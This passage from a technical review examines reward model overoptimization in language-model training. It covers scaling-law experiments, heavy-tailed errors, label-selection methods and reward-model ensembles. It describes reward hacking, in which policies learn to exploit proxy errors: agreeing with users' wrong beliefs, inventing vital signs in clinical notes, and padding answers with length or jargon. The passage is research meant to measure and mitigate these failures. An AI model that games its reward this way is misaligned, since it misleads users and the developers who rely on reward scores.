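Rho and Lee tested the idea with a small language model that wrote film reviews. A sentiment classifier determined whether each review was positive enough to be acceptable, and random noise simulated the annotators' choices. They counted *false acceptances*, cases in which the selected response had a predicted score above zero but a true score below it. The number rose from 104 with one sample per prompt to 210 with best-of-32, because a larger sample gives an overrated response more chances to be selected.

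To compensate, they raise the bar as the number of samples grows. If $F(t)$ is the share of responses to difficult prompts that score at most $t$, they choose the bar $\tau_n$ so that

$$F(\tau_n)^n = F(0).$$

If 90% of such responses score below zero, the bar for 16 samples is at about the 99.3rd percentile. The method generates 16 responses, stops if the best one clears the bar, and otherwise generates 16 more and applies a higher bar. This reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63, while the average true score of the selected responses fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

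Both methods used the same kind of reward model, so the reduction comes from the higher threshold and not from the reject option alone. The reported precision and false-positive rates imply that the higher threshold also rejected about a third of the acceptable responses that a threshold of zero would have accepted, a loss that the average score does not reflect. The simulated annotators applied the same standard to every prompt, so the experiment does not test whether real annotators are consistent enough for the zero to be reliable.

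## Overoptimization against a known gold reward: the Gao, Schulman and Hilton experiments

Drawing more samples let more bad responses through in Rho and Lee's film-review simulation, and the gold reward soon fell in two of Fang and colleagues' PPO runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) provides the standard measurements of this kind of decline.

### A reward model in place of people

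Measuring a policy's true quality throughout an optimization run would take far more human judgements than most researchers can collect. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human judges with a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score is the gold reward. They compared 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair to the same prompt, and labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

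They then optimized a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling with $n$ up to 60,000 and, separately, PPO without a KL penalty. They recorded both the proxy and gold rewards throughout.

One of their prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100, an answer about a tornado, had a higher proxy score (0.90) but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single prompts are often this erratic, and the regular patterns appear only in averages over many prompts.

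The experiments measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this omission as the main limitation.

### The fitted curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward, measured from its starting value, closely follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

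The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the optimization method and the proxy (this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient). Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down.

Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for RL. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gold reward there is 1.25 above its starting value. Drawing more samples than this lowers the average gold reward of the selected responses.

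Gao and colleagues found both the best-of-n and RL formulas by trial rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The RL formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right near the start of training, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they tolerated more optimization. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons from 2,000 helped substantially, but training on the same 2,000 for four epochs made no difference. The experiments also provided weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how much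 data they were trained on. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize.

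The KL penalty result is more troubling because the penalty is the usual defence against overoptimization. In these experiments, it raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold reward at that divergence. It affected the gold reward only by making training settle earlier on the same curve, as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

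They also used the RL formula to estimate how much it helps to collect fresh comparisons during training, as Bai and colleagues did. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages with a new reward model for each, and the constants stay the same, the final gold reward is higher by $\beta d \log k$. They did not test this extrapolation.

The experiments provide causal evidence that optimization lowers the gold reward, because the researchers controlled the amount of optimization and changed the proxy's size and data separately. They provide much weaker evidence about why the gold reward falls.

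### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the RL formula to direct preference optimization and related methods, which have no separate reward model. It replaced the gold reward with win rates judged by GPT-4, and the formula fit these with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula, so the logarithmic term is not well established. Win rates still declined after correcting for response length.

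Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the peak gold reward grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

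Without label noise, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variance in peak gold reward. It fitted much better than growth with $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but for the smallest proxy its fit was indistinguishable from that of growth with $\log M$. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper bound. If gold rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy with KL divergence $K$ that relies on $M$ comparisons can gain more than

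$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits what a policy can gain by moving a distance $K$, even with perfect information. The second limits what the data can support, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. In this model a comparison carries no information about any response outside the pair, whereas a real reward model is useful because it generalizes.

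Every prompt in the experiment contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The law may therefore describe the benefit of more varied prompts as much as that of more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

The decline begins at very different KL divergences in different settings. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between training steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. This is a correlation within one training run, but the drop is too large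 to be chance.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues' curves as evidence that reward hacking is a structural instability of training against proxies. This claim goes further than the data support, because better proxies moved the peak in gold reward.

### Selection with normal errors

The proxy predicts more improvement than the policy delivers. In the simplest model of selection, this overstatement is a different problem from the decline in gold reward, although it makes miscalibration seem a likely cause of that decline.

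Suppose a response has true quality $X$ and proxy score $X + Z$, where $Z$ is the proxy's error, and $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 responses by proxy score has an average proxy score of $1.77 \times 1.41 \approx 2.50$.

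Gao and colleagues give the formula for its true quality. With all means at zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)} = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The average true quality is therefore 1.25, so the proxy overstates the gain by a factor of two. The other half of the score is error, because selection favours responses with large positive errors as well as good ones. A larger $n$ still always gives a better response on average.

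Now suppose a rare trick, like the one in the earlier calibration example, gives one response in 1,000 a proxy score of 10, although that response's true quality is average (zero).

| Responses sampled | Proxy score of the best, normal errors only | True quality, normal errors only | True quality, with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
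| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The last column rises and then falls, as the gold reward did in the experiments. Yet the proxy with the trick orders 74.95% of random pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the proxy without it, a difference too small for any ordinary accuracy test to detect.

### Why rescaling the scores does not help

In the version without the trick, a developer can calibrate the proxy perfectly by halving every score. The best of 16 then has an average score of 1.25, which matches its true quality. The forecast is now accurate, but the developer still selects the same response.

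Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so applying any strictly increasing function to them leaves the best-of-n gold curve unchanged. Such functions include temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive slope and more flexible increasing curves. The function can even differ from prompt to prompt.

Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on all-or-nothing labels, which left them miscalibrated, so they rescaled each proxy's scores to fit the gold model's preference probabilities on validation data. They did this after the experiments and note that it cannot affect best-of-n. The curves showing a fall in gold reward are therefore for proxies with a fitted scale.

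In KL-regularized training, multiplying the scores by a positive constant is equivalent to changing the KL penalty coefficient, so the highest gold reward attainable by tuning that coefficient stays the same. A nonlinear change, such as capping high scores, can alter that maximum.

So miscalibration in a narrower sense explains the decline, but a wrong scale does not. In the example with the trick, responses that score 10 have a true quality of zero, while responses that score 4 have an average quality of 2. A calibration curve that was accurate at every score would turn downwards at the top, so the trick responses would no longer rank first. The data for such a curve is hard to get, because a random sample of labelled responses contains very few with the trick, or none.

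Gao and colleagues similarly argue that some other kind of error must be present, because independent normal errors can't produce the decline in their curves. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data, such as ones that have grown past the lengths at which longer responses tended to be better. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing such errors.

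### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when a few reward model errors are extremely large. A score has a *heavy tail* if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-ct}$ for every $c > 0$. They prove that if the scores of the starting policy's responses have such a tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

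Suppose a score under the starting policy exceeds any $t$ above 1 with probability $1/t^2$. A new policy that raises the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds about 10 or more to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only 0.08. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 adds at least as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. If scores were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

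If the extreme scores come from errors and true quality has a light tail, quality barely changes, because the new policy answers almost exactly as the old one did. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. They prove a similar result for selection. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of responses above a threshold returns to that of random responses as the threshold rises. A KL penalty does not prevent this, but a bounded reward would.

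The conclusion reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. If quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average quality then grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks.

These theorems describe extreme optimization, and true quality can still fall before that point. If the trick responses in the earlier example varied in quality like any others, and the trick added 10 to the score, the error would be light-tailed and independent of quality. True quality would still fall from 1.6 at $n = 100$ to about 1.0 at $n = 1{,}000$ before eventually recovering.

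Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring token sequences found one with a score of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. That sequence was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13, but it would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

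The evidence suggests that scores are light-tailed, at least in these models, so Gao and colleagues probably did not observe catastrophic Goodhart. The reassuring theorem may not apply either, because it assumes that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues expect that real errors are not. For example, a response may get an inflated score because it is long or flattering.

### Choosing which responses to label

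If a few rare errors cause the decline, correcting them should prevent it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. In their setup, a developer has a cheap judge and can afford a small number of expert labels to correct it before policy training. The experiments varied only the source of the labelled responses.

The obvious source is the starting policy. Its typical responses, however, seldom include the ones that the judge overrates and that training will make common. Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Let $h$ be the true reward, $r$ the corrected one and $\rho$ the distribution of labelled responses. In the notation used for policy training earlier, where $\beta$ is the price of KL divergence, the trained policy falls short of the best achievable objective by at most

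$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\; C(\rho)\; \text{Var}_\rho(h - r).$$

The variance measures the error that remains on the kind of responses the experts labelled. A constant error has no variance, which is consistent with a prompt offset having no effect on the optimal policy. The coverage factor $C(\rho)$ is the largest ratio, over all responses and plausible trained policies, of the probability that the policy gives a response to the probability that the response is labelled. It is huge when training could make common a response that is almost never labelled.

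Their method, *envelope sampling*, minimizes the worst-case coverage factor. It samples each response in proportion to the highest probability that any plausible trained policy would give it. In practice, the developer optimizes a policy against the uncorrected judge, draws responses from that policy and keeps the less probable ones more often. The guarantee assumes that both the true reward and the corrected reward lie within a certain distance of the original judge, an assumption the developer usually cannot check.

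The first experiment used trivia questions on which the user had stated a wrong belief. The policy chose between the correct answer and the user's answer, and was initially wrong 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimizing the policy against it raised the error rate to 37.7%. The researchers then replaced the judge's score with the true reward on every answer that received a label.

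| Source of the labelled answers | Error rate after 256 labels | Draws needed to label all 116 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | above 33% | more than 14,000 |
| Envelope sampling | 2.1% | about 450 |

In the second experiment, a 4-billion-parameter policy wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a language-model judge scored their completeness. The judge gave credit for recorded vital signs, even when the policy had invented them. A stronger model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When the eight notes came from the starting policy, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from envelope sampling, the share after training was 1.0%.

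Both repairs count as recalibration, but neither is an increasing function of the old score, because they lower the scores of particular responses and so change which ones rank highest. They worked only when the labels covered the harmful errors, which is the most direct evidence that such errors cause the decline.

The experiments limit how far the result generalizes. The trivia experiment had two possible answers per question, and the researchers calculated the optimal policy exactly instead of training one. In the clinical experiment, a language model supplied the reference ratings in place of physicians. Envelope sampling also did more to prevent harm than to improve responses there. It raised the average rating only from 0.651 to 0.658, while the other source lowered it to 0.563. A simpler alternative is to label samples from the policy optimized against the judge, without the extra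 weight on rare ones, but Dandapanthula and colleagues found that the extra weight was needed when the judge overrated different bad responses by different amounts.

### Hidden-state norms

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that the main source of overoptimization is dispersion in the norms of the reward model's hidden states. The score is the product of three quantities: the norm (length) of the final layer's weight vector, the norm of the hidden state that represents the prompt and response, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The weight vector's norm stayed close to 1 throughout training. The score margins widened because the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses moved further apart, and the norms of those hidden states became more spread out.

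They use that word for a reward model that keeps improving on familiar data while it stops improving or gets worse on new prompts or on responses from unfamiliar language models. Most researchers would call this overfitting. Overfitting may lead to overoptimization of a policy, but the two are measured differently.

Their remedy is to add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss, equal to a small multiple of the squared average of all scores in a training batch. Reward models trained with this penalty agreed with the gold model, ArmoRM, better than ordinary ones did on all four kinds of test data. In policy training with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the gold reward stagnated in the second half of training with the ordinary model but kept rising with the penalized one.

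This experiment varies the penalty directly, and the penalty appears to help. The evidence about hidden-state norms is only correlational, because their dispersion fell in the same models that became more robust. The formula also makes the proposed mechanism doubtful. Hong and colleagues state that the penalty pulls each response's score toward zero in proportion to that score, which would restrain extreme scores. But the derivative of a squared batch average depends only on that average and is the same for every response in the batch. If a batch has two responses that score 100 and −100, the average is zero and so is the penalty. As written, the formula constrains the average score but does not directly limit the spread, so either the benefit arises indirectly or the code differs from the formula.

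The penalty had mixed effects on ranking in larger models. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs with subtle differences, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. The overall score hardly changed, at 70.1% without the penalty and 70.0% with it.

### Reward error measured by win rate

How much reward errors can hurt best-of-n depends on how the errors are measured. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) measured a reward model's error by the average squared difference $\varepsilon^2$ between its score and the true reward, and found that the worst-case loss in expected reward grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$. It concluded that best-of-n is statistically suboptimal and that a more complicated method, which penalizes responses the starting policy rarely gives, does better.

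Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to squared error as the measure because multiplying every score by 10 changes it without changing which response is chosen. They instead use the probability that the reward model ranks two responses from the starting policy differently from the true reward. Without ties, this *pairwise error* is one minus the pairwise accuracy. They also judge the outcome by win rate against the starting policy rather than by expected reward.

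Under these definitions, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. With pairwise error $\varepsilon$, its win rate falls short of a target policy's by at most a constant times

$$n\,\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon) + \text{(a term for good responses that } n \text{ samples are likely to miss)}.$$

The first term grows with $n$ because best-of-n can make a response up to $n$ times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If the reward model errs on one response in 1,000, best-of-16 selects such a response at most 1.6% of the time. The second term shrinks as $n$ grows. Sriraman and Block prove that no other method that uses only sampled responses and their scores can do substantially better in the worst case.

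The conclusion changes because a win rate counts each response as one win or one loss, however large its reward. The rare responses whose large rewards dominate the average in the earlier worst case therefore can't have an outsized effect on the win rate.

Best-of-n still gets worse when $n$ is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a fix that draws many responses, keeps the top $1/M$ of them by score and returns one of those at random. In the trick example with $M = 16$ and 10,000 samples, 625 responses remain, and about 10 of them contain the trick. The returned response therefore contains the trick about 1.6% of the time, and its true quality averages about 1.4. Choosing the highest-scoring response would give one with the trick almost every time. Once $M$ is fixed, drawing more samples does no harm, but the developer still has to choose $M$.

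These results are all theorems, and the bound is informative only for very accurate reward models. At a pairwise error of 0.25, $n\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ exceeds 1 at $n = 4$, which makes the bound uninformative because a win rate can't fall short by more than 1. Bai and colleagues' final preference model disagreed with 26% to 33% of human labels. Some of that disagreement was label noise, but the true error was probably far from negligible. Best-of-n often works well at such error rates because real errors are more spread out than in the worst case, where they are all among the highest scores. Pairwise accuracy does not measure how concentrated the errors are.

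Win rate also doesn't measure how bad a loss is. Whitfill and Slocum raised the same objection to preference data. When a few responses could do serious harm, expected reward is the better measure, and the case for best-of-n is weaker.

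## Ensembles of reward models: Google's twenty-five T5 models

The errors that cause overoptimization are hard to find because few labelled responses reveal them. With an ensemble, a developer can look for them without new labels by distrusting responses that the members score differently. This can only work if the members make different mistakes.

### Twenty-five models with nearly equal accuracy

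Eisenstein and colleagues at Google built a set of reward models to find out how much such mistakes differ. They first pretrained five T5 language models, meaning they trained them from scratch on web text, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each language model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

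Two of the tasks, TL;DR and Helpfulness, used human comparisons. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, and Helpfulness contains the dialogues that Bai and colleagues collected. A third task, XSum/NLI, rewarded news summaries for being consistent with the article, and its reward models learned from labels on single texts.

The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. At 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% on TL;DR and 69.2% on Helpfulness, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones 55% to 61% of the time, depending on the task and model size. Models from the same pretraining run chose different ones about 30% to 45% of the time.

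Two different choices can be equally good, so other models' scores for the chosen response are more informative. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 responses on TL;DR, the average score it gave rose by 2.21. The average rose by 1.96 when other models from the same pretraining run scored the responses, and by 1.68 when models from different runs did. Models with the same pretraining therefore share more errors. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues' test, which used two similar reward models, may have understated overoptimization for this reason.

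The reward models also agreed less as RLHF went on. Every 2,000 training steps, the researchers sampled five responses per prompt and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell most with a weak KL penalty, and it was lower for pairs of models from different pretraining runs. Some of this drop may be harmless, since a trained policy's responses can become more alike in quality and so harder to rank.

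### Offsets in an ensemble

Before combining the scores, the researchers had to deal with prompt offsets. Suppose model 1 scores response A at 1 and response B at 2, while model 2 scores A at 5 and B at 4. The last two rows of the table subtract 10 from both of model 2's scores.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
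| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A, after the shift | 1 | −5 | −2 | −5 | −5 |
| B, after the shift | 2 | −6 | −2 | −6 | −6 |

Neither model's ranking has changed, but the minimum now selects A instead of B, and so does the mean minus the standard deviation. If the offsets differ by enough, the minimum always comes from the model with the lowest offset, and the other models have no effect on the ranking.

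The fix is the centering penalty mentioned earlier. The training loss for a pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)\big)^2,$$

with $\eta = 0.01$ in these experiments. (The paper prints the second term with a plus sign in an objective that it maximizes, but the term only makes sense as a penalty.) Perfect centering in the example would give A and B scores of −0.5 and 0.5 from model 1, and 0.5 and −0.5 from model 2. Every rule then produces a tie, which is reasonable when two models disagree equally strongly. Centering does not equalize the scales, so a member with wider margins still has more influence.

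### Rules for combining scores

Eisenstein and colleagues tried combining the scores of five reward models by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Other researchers subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table applies these rules to the earlier example of a trick that earns a bad response a score of 10. In one column the trick works on only one model and the other four give the response 0, and in the next column it works on all five.

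| Rule | Trick works on one member | Trick works on all five | Good response that every member scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Median | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Minimum | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −2 | 10 | 3 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −6 | 10 | 3 |

When the trick works on one member, every rule, including the plain mean, ranks the good response first. The more cautious rules help when the error is larger. If that member gave the bad response 20, the bad response's mean would be 4, which would beat the good response, but the other four rules would still rank the good response first. However, under the cautious rules, one member with an unreasonably low score can block a good response. When the trick works on all five members, the standard deviation is zero and no rule helps.

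### Gains from separate pretraining runs

The researchers compared *fine-tuning ensembles*, whose five members share one pretraining run, with *pretraining ensembles*, whose five members each come from a different run. A larger T5 reward model supplied the gold reward. For reward models with 3 billion parameters, the table shows how often the response selected by best-of-n beat a response from the starting policy on gold reward.

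| Selected by | TL;DR, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretraining ensemble, median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Pretraining ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The plain mean did best on both tasks, although it doesn't penalize disagreement between the models. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging out individual models' errors. The cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on TL;DR.

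RLHF moves the policy much further than best-of-n does, and the differences there were larger. For each KL coefficient, the researchers trained a policy roughly to convergence. These are the gold rewards on Helpfulness with the smallest reward models:

| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
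| 0.050 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, the gold reward was already falling by the time the coefficient dropped to 0.05. The pretraining ensemble delayed the decline and made it much smaller, but did not prevent it. With larger reward models, the pretraining ensembles showed no such decline over the range tested.

Comparing policies at the same KL coefficient slightly favours ensembles, because averaging reward models that disagree shrinks the score differences between responses and makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. This can't explain the whole advantage, since pretraining ensembles also achieved higher gold rewards at the same KL divergence.

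The gold model may score responses too highly, however, because it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to judge. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data, to compare responses. Ensembles again did better than single models, but these comparisons showed more overoptimization in RLHF than the gold model's scores had, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point.

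### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five changes in the trained policies' outputs that the pretraining ensembles did not prevent. On Helpfulness, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were in list format. After RLHF, the share was roughly 50% for policies trained with three of the five individual members and for the policy trained with the ensemble. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the post. Annotators had preferred longer summaries, but the difference was much smaller. On XSum/NLI, the policies wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which makes factual errors less likely but the summaries less informative. Ensembles brought little improvement on this task, probably because every reward model gave high scores to the same simple strategy.

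A simple model of the errors explains both the gains and the failures. Suppose a reward model's error on a response is the sum of three independent parts. The first is shared by all reward models for the task and has variance $S$. The second is shared by reward models from the same pretraining run and has variance $P$. The third is specific to the fine-tuning run and has variance $F$.

| Ensemble of five | Error variance of the mean score | Expected disagreement between members |
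|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | $S + P + F/5$ | $F$ |
| Different pretraining runs | $S + (P + F)/5$ | $P + F$ |

Separate pretraining runs reduce $P$ and make it visible as disagreement between members. The common part $S$ stays at full size in both ensembles and doesn't contribute to their disagreement, so adding members cannot reveal it. RLHF makes this problem worse because the policy moves towards responses unlike the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

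### A more favourable synthetic test

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the proxy-and-gold design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They trained five proxies on the same data with different fine-tuning seeds, mostly with 44 million parameters each, and optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them.

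They compared the mean, the minimum (which they call worst-case optimization) and a variance penalty:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\,\text{Var}_i\big(r_i(x,y)\big).$$

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, all three rules raised the final gold reward above the average for single proxies, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the gold model's zero lies, so the order of the methods is more informative than the size of the gains. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

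In PPO without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, this took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. The variance penalty also kept the policy away from responses on which the members disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized their mean, but only by about 20% with the penalty.

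The type of ensemble can't explain why these results are better than Google's, because Coste and colleagues used only fine-tuning ensembles, the weaker kind in Google's experiments. Four other differences probably matter more.

- The gold model defines the truth in the synthetic test. If it overrates long answers and the proxies learn this from its labels, longer answers count as an improvement. The Google team found its surviving hacks by examining the responses directly.
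- Small proxies and randomly flipped labels make errors that vary a lot between training runs, which are the errors that an ensemble can detect. The Google results fit this explanation, since cautious rules helped there only with the smaller models.
- The policy's own starting version wrote the responses in the synthetic training data, so the proxies began on familiar ground. The Helpfulness responses came from a different and much larger language model.
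- Coste and colleagues recorded the gold reward over a fixed number of PPO steps, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained to convergence at each KL coefficient. A policy that has not finished training may not yet have found the errors.

In both studies, ensembles usually beat single models. The synthetic study shows that cautious rules can stop overoptimization when the members make different errors. It provides little evidence about errors that all members share because of annotators' habits or common training data.

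### Does disagreement predict error?

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that directly measured the link between disagreement and error, with discouraging results. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned ensembles of reward models from a single language model, giving each member a newly initialized final layer and a different random half of the data.

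They first used the ensemble for active learning, in which the developer asks for labels only on the comparisons that seem most informative. If disagreement among the members reflected what they had yet to learn, labelling the pairs with the most disagreement should raise accuracy faster than labelling random pairs. With 4,096 labels on TL;DR, accuracy rose no faster than it did with random pairs.

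The selection method or the dataset could have caused this, so they also tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained one reward model on all the data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement predicted error only weakly.

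The reward models' preference probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated, so a reliability diagram would not have revealed the problem.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members of their ensemble were too similar because they had the same pretraining. The Google experiments support that explanation, though they measured agreement and policy quality instead of repeating the correlation test.

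### Averaging the weights

Running five reward models during policy training takes about five times as much memory and computation as running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights into a single network. This works when all the models start from the same pretrained network, because their weights then stay close enough during fine-tuning that the average is also a good model.

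In summarization experiments, a policy trained with a reward model made by averaging the weights of six others won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with the best single one. The language model that had labelled the training data also judged these comparisons, so the win rate reflects that model's preferences. Averaging weights also beat averaging scores, but the researchers tested only two-model score ensembles to save computing resources. Averaging the weights of ten models instead of six delayed overoptimization but did not raise peak performance.

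They explain the advantage of weight averaging over score averaging with a simplified two-layer model. The score depends on features of the response, and each training run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. To affect the score, a feature needs both a detector in one layer and a weight in the next. Averaging the scores of many models gives the feature an influence proportional to $p_j$. Averaging the weights makes the detector and the next layer's weight each proportional to $p_j$, so the feature's influence is proportional to $p_j^2$. A feature that one run in five learns keeps 20% of its influence in a score ensemble but only 4% in the weight-averaged network. This fits a test with 25% wrong labels, in which the weight-averaged network reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the score ensemble did and was more accurate on new data.

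A feature that every run learns has $p_j = 1$ and keeps its full influence under both methods, so Ramé and colleagues expect that a preference for long summaries would survive if all the members had it. Weight averaging also discards the disagreement between members, which a developer could otherwise use as a warning.

### Uncertainty from a single model

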